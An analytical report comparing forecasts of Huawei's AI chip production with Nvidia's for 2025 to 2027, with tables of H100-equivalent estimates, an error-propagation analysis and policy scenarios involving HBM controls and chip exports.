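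The table gives these forecasts as fractions of Nvidia's 2025 total, which is about 11.8 million H100-equivalents (H100e) based on McGuire's inputs. The conversion to H100e uses Epoch AI's averages of 0.77 for a 910C and 0.35 for a 910B.

| Source | Chips | What the number covers | Million H100e | Share of Nvidia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | up to 200,000 | capacity, perhaps all-Chinese chips only | 0.15 | 1.3% |
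| Bloomberg, headline figure | 300,000 | 910Cs only | 0.23 | 1.9% |
| Bloomberg, all dies | up to 700,000 | output, including dies already in stock | 0.37 | 3.1% |
| Mizuho | 700,000 | shipments, all 910 models | no split given | – |
| Bernstein | 700,000 | half 910B, half 910C | 0.39 | 3.3% |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | shipments, 81% of them 910Cs | 0.55 | 4.7% |
| McGuire, high case | 800,000 | production, all 910Cs | 0.61 | 5.2% |
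| Epoch AI, 2026 estimate | 800,000 | production, three-quarters 910Cs | 0.53 | 4.5% |

All these numbers count finished packages, except Bloomberg's larger total, which is based on dies. The forecasts that include the 910B are all between 700,000 and 805,000, but they differ much more in their mix of 910Bs and 910Cs. Bloomberg and Bernstein expected 300,000 to 350,000 910Cs, while SemiAnalysis expected 653,000. Because a 910C does about twice as much arithmetic as a 910B, the difference in mix accounts for most of the gap between 0.37 and 0.55 million H100e.

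McGuire described 800,000 chips as double the highest public estimate, although the forecasts from Mizuho and SemiAnalysis were already public. The deliberately aggressive case turned out to match Epoch AI's later count. It is about 15% higher in computing power because it assumes that Huawei made only 910Cs. (The Wire China gives McGuire's own share for this case as 5.3%.)

The market research firm IDC provides a better check on SemiAnalysis than Epoch AI's count, which isn't independent because it relies on SemiAnalysis's figure for the 910C. IDC found that Huawei shipped about 812,000 AI chips in China in 2025, according to The Decoder's *Chinese chipmakers now control 41 percent of China's AI accelerator market*. IDC's number for Cambricon, 116,000, is within about 1% of the company's own total. But IDC also counts 2.2 million Nvidia cards in China that year, far more than the H20s Nvidia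 could have sold before the April ban. IDC probably counts smaller cards, so some of Huawei's 812,000 may be small inference cards.

### Why the share stayed in single digits

Nvidia's output was so large that each additional 100,000 910Cs raised Huawei's share by only about 0.65 percentage points. To reach a 10% share in 2025, Huawei would have needed about 1.5 million 910Cs. Those chips would have contained about 3.1 million dies, more than the entire stock Huawei obtained from TSMC.

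The same error matters much more to someone estimating supply inside China. Chinese customers got around 530,000 H100e from Huawei that year, not the 150,000 that Commerce's figure suggests. A forecast accurate enough for comparing Huawei with Nvidia could still mislead an official deciding how badly Chinese companies need foreign chips.

### Forecasts for 2026 so far

Huawei's plan from autumn 2025 now looks too low. Gulf News divides the plan's 1.6 million dies into 600,000 910Cs with two dies each and 100,000 of a new chip with four. That makes 700,000 packages, rather than the 800,000 that two dies per package would give. The new chip was apparently the 950DT, which has two logic dies, so the plan may also have counted dies that handle input and output.

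Huawei will probably deliver between 930,000 and 1.2 million chips this year, judging by its comments on the 950DT and 950PR. McGuire's median case of one million would then be close. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.5 million would be 25% to 60% too high for deliveries, though it could still be right for chips made. Half of Epoch AI's total also depends on Huawei's target of 750,000 950PRs, which RTHK (2026), Hong Kong's public broadcaster, attributes to two insiders.

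Huawei's expected revenue gives some support to Epoch AI's growth estimate. Wu reported in *Huawei expects AI chip revenue to hit ~$12B in 2026* that Huawei expects this revenue to rise about 60% from 2025. Epoch AI's figures imply 66% more computing power from 88% more chips. Revenue should grow more slowly than the chip count if cheaper 950PRs make up half of production, but rising prices make this only a rough check.

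The two most extreme forecasts appeared in American policy debates. In June 2026 testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, Feith (2026) cited an estimate from the think tank IFP that Huawei would make the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000 B300s in 2026, or 0.9% to 2.3% of the 6.89 million for the United States. Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei equals about 250,000 B300s by TPP and 390,000 at FP8, well above IFP's range by either measure.

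At the other extreme, the House Select Committee on China (2025) quoted a Bloomberg report that estimates of "a few million" 910Cs in 2026 had factored into the decision to allow H200 sales. Epoch AI expects 430,000. Making three million would take 24 million stacks of HBM, nearly twice what China stockpiled before the controls. Even three million 910Cs would supply only about 10% as much computing power as Nvidia's output.

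Forecasts of chip performance have changed about as much as forecasts of chip numbers. In autumn 2025 McGuire expected Nvidia's best chip of late 2027 to be 26 times as powerful as Huawei's. By December the estimate had fallen to 17 times, and the 960DT's new launch date lowers it to 8.75 if Rubin is still Nvidia's best chip. Huawei's projected share of output has changed far less because the company will probably make few 960DTs in 2027.

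### How the errors combine

Huawei's share depends on four inputs: the number of chips each company makes and the performance per chip on each side. Suppose each input could be wrong by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the errors are independent, they will rarely all push the share the same way. Multiplied errors add up on a logarithmic scale, so the combined error is the square root of the sum of their squares:

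√(4 × (ln 1.5)²) = 2 × 0.405 = 0.81

e^0.81 = 2.25

An estimated share of 4% could therefore mean a true share anywhere from 1.8% to 9%. If each input has a 90% chance of being within a factor of 1.5 of its true value, the estimated share has about a 90% chance of being within a factor of 2.25.

A factor of 1.5 seems about right for the number of chips Huawei makes but too wide for some of the other inputs. For example, Epoch AI's revenue model was about 15% below Nvidia's own count of Blackwell chips. Factors of 1.5 for Huawei's chip count, 1.25 for its chips' performance, 1.2 for Nvidia's chip count and 1.3 for Nvidia's mix of chips give a combined factor of about 1.75. Epoch AI's 3.8% for 2026 would then have a range of 2.2% to 6.7%. Huawei's chip count contributes about half of the variance, so better data on it would narrow the range most.

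Correlated errors can make the range much wider. Poor yields at SMIC could reduce the number of chips and, if Huawei has to switch off faulty parts of the dies, their ratings too. If Huawei's two errors always had the same direction and size, the combined factor in the first example would rise from 2.25 to 2.7, and the range would be 1.5% to 11%. In the worst case, where all four errors push the share the same way, the factor would be 1.5⁴, or about 5, and the range would be 0.8% to 20%.

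Some shared errors cancel out instead, such as a worldwide HBM shortage that reduces both companies' output.

The agreement between McGuire's and Epoch AI's projections adds little certainty, because they share sources. Both take Huawei's ratings from its announcements, and both use SemiAnalysis for other inputs. McGuire uses it for the specifications of unreleased Nvidia chips. Epoch AI uses it for memory production in China and the rest of the world, so an error by SemiAnalysis could affect both sides of the comparison. Averaging two independent estimates, each uncertain by a factor of 2.25, would reduce the uncertainty to a factor of about 1.8, but the shared sources make the reduction smaller here.

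### How wrong the 2027 estimate would have to be

For 2027, a reasonable central estimate is 0.9 million H100e for Huawei and 50 million for Nvidia, which puts Huawei at 1.8% of Nvidia's total. The table shows what Huawei would need to reach higher percentages if Nvidia's total stays the same. The last column assumes that Huawei makes no more chips than in the central estimate, which is about 1.8 million chips if all of them are 950s.

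| Share of Nvidia in 2027 | Huawei's output, million H100e | Multiple of the estimate | 950s needed, millions | Or average FP8 rating, PFLOPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 | 5.6 | 10 | 5.6 |
| 25% | 12.5 | 14 | 25 | 14 |
| 50% | 25 | 28 | 50 | 28 |

Making ten million 950s would use about half of SMIC's advanced capacity, assuming a generous estimate of that capacity and the yields in Epoch AI's phone-chip example. A 25% share would require more than SMIC's entire advanced capacity.

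Better chips alone wouldn't bring Huawei to 10% either. If all of its 1.8 million chips were 960DTs, its share would double to 3.6%. If they were all 960PRs and the comparison used TPP, its share would be about 7%. To reach 10% with the same number of chips, Huawei would need an average of 5.6 PFLOPS per chip at FP8, well beyond the 970, which it plans for 2028. So the early 960 launch that Peddie describes can't bring Huawei to 10% unless the company also makes far more chips.

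If Huawei's chips ran at 100% utilisation and Nvidia's at 30%, Huawei's effective share would rise only from 1.8% to 6%. Even at 100% utilisation, Huawei could reach 10% only if Nvidia's customers achieved less than 18%.

A combination of errors is more plausible. Twice as many chips, twice the performance per chip and 1.4 times Nvidia's utilisation would bring Huawei to 10%. If one standard deviation is a factor of 1.5 for each input, the simple error calculation gives about a 2% chance of underestimating Huawei by that combined factor of 5.6, and less than a 0.1% chance of underestimating it by a factor of 14. Both probabilities are probably too low because the calculation leaves out shared errors and changes in policy.

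McGuire's claim that Huawei would still be below half of Nvidia's total after a hundredfold increase in production depends on how many chips Huawei made in 2025 and how many Nvidia makes in 2027. Starting from 400,000 chips, Huawei would make 40 million of its 950 chips, equal to 40% of an Nvidia total of 50 million H100e. Starting from 800,000, now the best estimate for 2025, it would reach 81%. The claim is therefore true with McGuire's own Nvidia total, which is about twice as large, but not necessarily with the 50 million total. The practical point still holds, because 80 million chips would be about four times what SMIC could make with all its advanced capacity.

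In Epoch AI's smuggling scenario for 2028, Huawei would smuggle in ten times its domestic supply of HBM. That would give it about as much HBM as Nvidia but only about 11% of Nvidia's total computing power, because Nvidia would still get nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte. To exceed 11%, Huawei would need better chips, more logic per gigabyte or even more memory.

### Events that would change the numbers

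A forecast can also fail because conditions change after it is made. Better data would show how many 910Cs Huawei made in 2025, but next year's export policy would still be uncertain.

Changes in Nvidia's exports to China, such as those of the H200, have a large effect on China's installed stock but almost none on Huawei's output. The first official confirmation that Nvidia had begun shipping H200s to China came at a House hearing in July 2026, according to Legis1, and by mid-November Nvidia had stopped.

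Lifting the controls on high-bandwidth memory (HBM) would help Huawei more than any other single change to US policy. Patel and colleagues thought Huawei could make 5 million 910Cs in 2026 with unlimited HBM. Those chips would have about 17% of Nvidia's computing power, though the forecast probably overestimates the supply of logic dies. If tighter controls stopped Chinese HBM production completely, Huawei would be left with 750,000 950PRs, or about 0.8% of Nvidia's 2027 output.

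If CXMT's expansion ran a year ahead of forecasts, Huawei's 2027 share would be about 2.7%. If delays cut Rubins from four-fifths to two-fifths of Nvidia's 2027 chips, Nvidia's output would fall to about 35 million H100e and Huawei's share would rise to 2.6%. If Nvidia put a third less HBM in each chip, it could make up to 50% more chips from the same supply, provided that TSMC could make enough dies. Huawei's share of arithmetic would then fall to 1.2%.

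A disruption at TSMC would hurt Nvidia most. If Nvidia lost half of its 2027 output, Huawei's share would be 3.6%. For Huawei to reach 10%, Nvidia would have to lose more than four-fifths of its output. Huawei might be hurt too, since Patel and colleagues believe it still gets its network switches and data-centre processors from TSMC through shell companies. Because Nvidia's customers would keep the chips they already had, even a long stoppage would change installed stock much more slowly than yearly output.

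### Ratios and years behind

Analysts express the gap either as a ratio or as the number of years Huawei is behind. Converting one into the other requires a growth rate:

years behind = ln(ratio) ÷ ln(Nvidia's yearly growth factor)

The central estimate for 2027 gives a ratio of 56. That is a lag of 5.8 years if Nvidia's output doubles every year, but only 4.4 years if it grows 2.5-fold a year. The lag can therefore seem shorter just because Nvidia is growing faster, even if the ratio hasn't changed.

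The ratio can also grow while the lag in years stays the same. Epoch AI puts Huawei's chips three to four years behind Nvidia's throughout the decade, while the FP4 ratio rises from 6.75 to 17.5 in about a year. Huawei's lag in total output, by contrast, will grow by a full year if its production stays flat in 2027, however fast Nvidia grows.

The number of years also depends on which milestone the analyst chooses. McGuire told ChinaTalk that Huawei would be five years behind because it wouldn't match the H100, from late 2022, until late 2027. With the 960DT's new launch date, the same calculation gives a little over four years. This calculation is based on when a chip appears and doesn't account for how many Huawei can make. Some claims are about AI in general rather than chips. In the same week as Kessler's testimony, David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, said China was only three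 to six months behind the US in AI.

A ratio is useful because it includes volume, but it doesn't show what the smaller total can do. Huawei's share could fall because Nvidia grew faster, even if Huawei's customers gained computing power every year. A 2% share also doesn't show whether Chinese companies have enough chips for a particular model or service.

### What is most and least certain

The safest claim is that Nvidia will make far more computing power than Huawei in both 2026 and 2027. To catch up, Huawei would have to make 26 times its estimated output in 2026 and 56 times in 2027, far beyond any plausible error in counting. A wider gap in 2027 is less certain, because it depends on Huawei's output growing more slowly than Nvidia's. The loss of Huawei's memory stockpile makes that likely, but a surge in 950PR production or a long Rubin delay could prevent it.

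The order of magnitude of the gap is also fairly certain. Nearly every detailed forecast for 2026 puts Huawei's AI compute below 10% of Nvidia's. Huawei would reach 10% in 2027 only if the forecasts contained several large errors in the same direction or memory supply changed greatly. The forecasts share many sources, so the size of the gap is a stronger reason for confidence than their agreement.

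Exact shares are much less reliable. With an error factor of 2.25, the 1.8% estimate for 2027 has a range of 0.8% to 4%. That range is much wider than the difference between 1.5% and 2%, or between measuring in TPP and in FP8.

Realised performance is the least certain of all. McGuire expects real-world tests to widen Nvidia's lead, but well-tuned 910C systems have matched the H100's utilisation in inference, and there is little public data on the 950. Rated arithmetic performance can even rank two chips wrongly for a given task. Nvidia's H20 has only about 15% of the H100's arithmetic performance, yet ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues it may be the better chip for inference.
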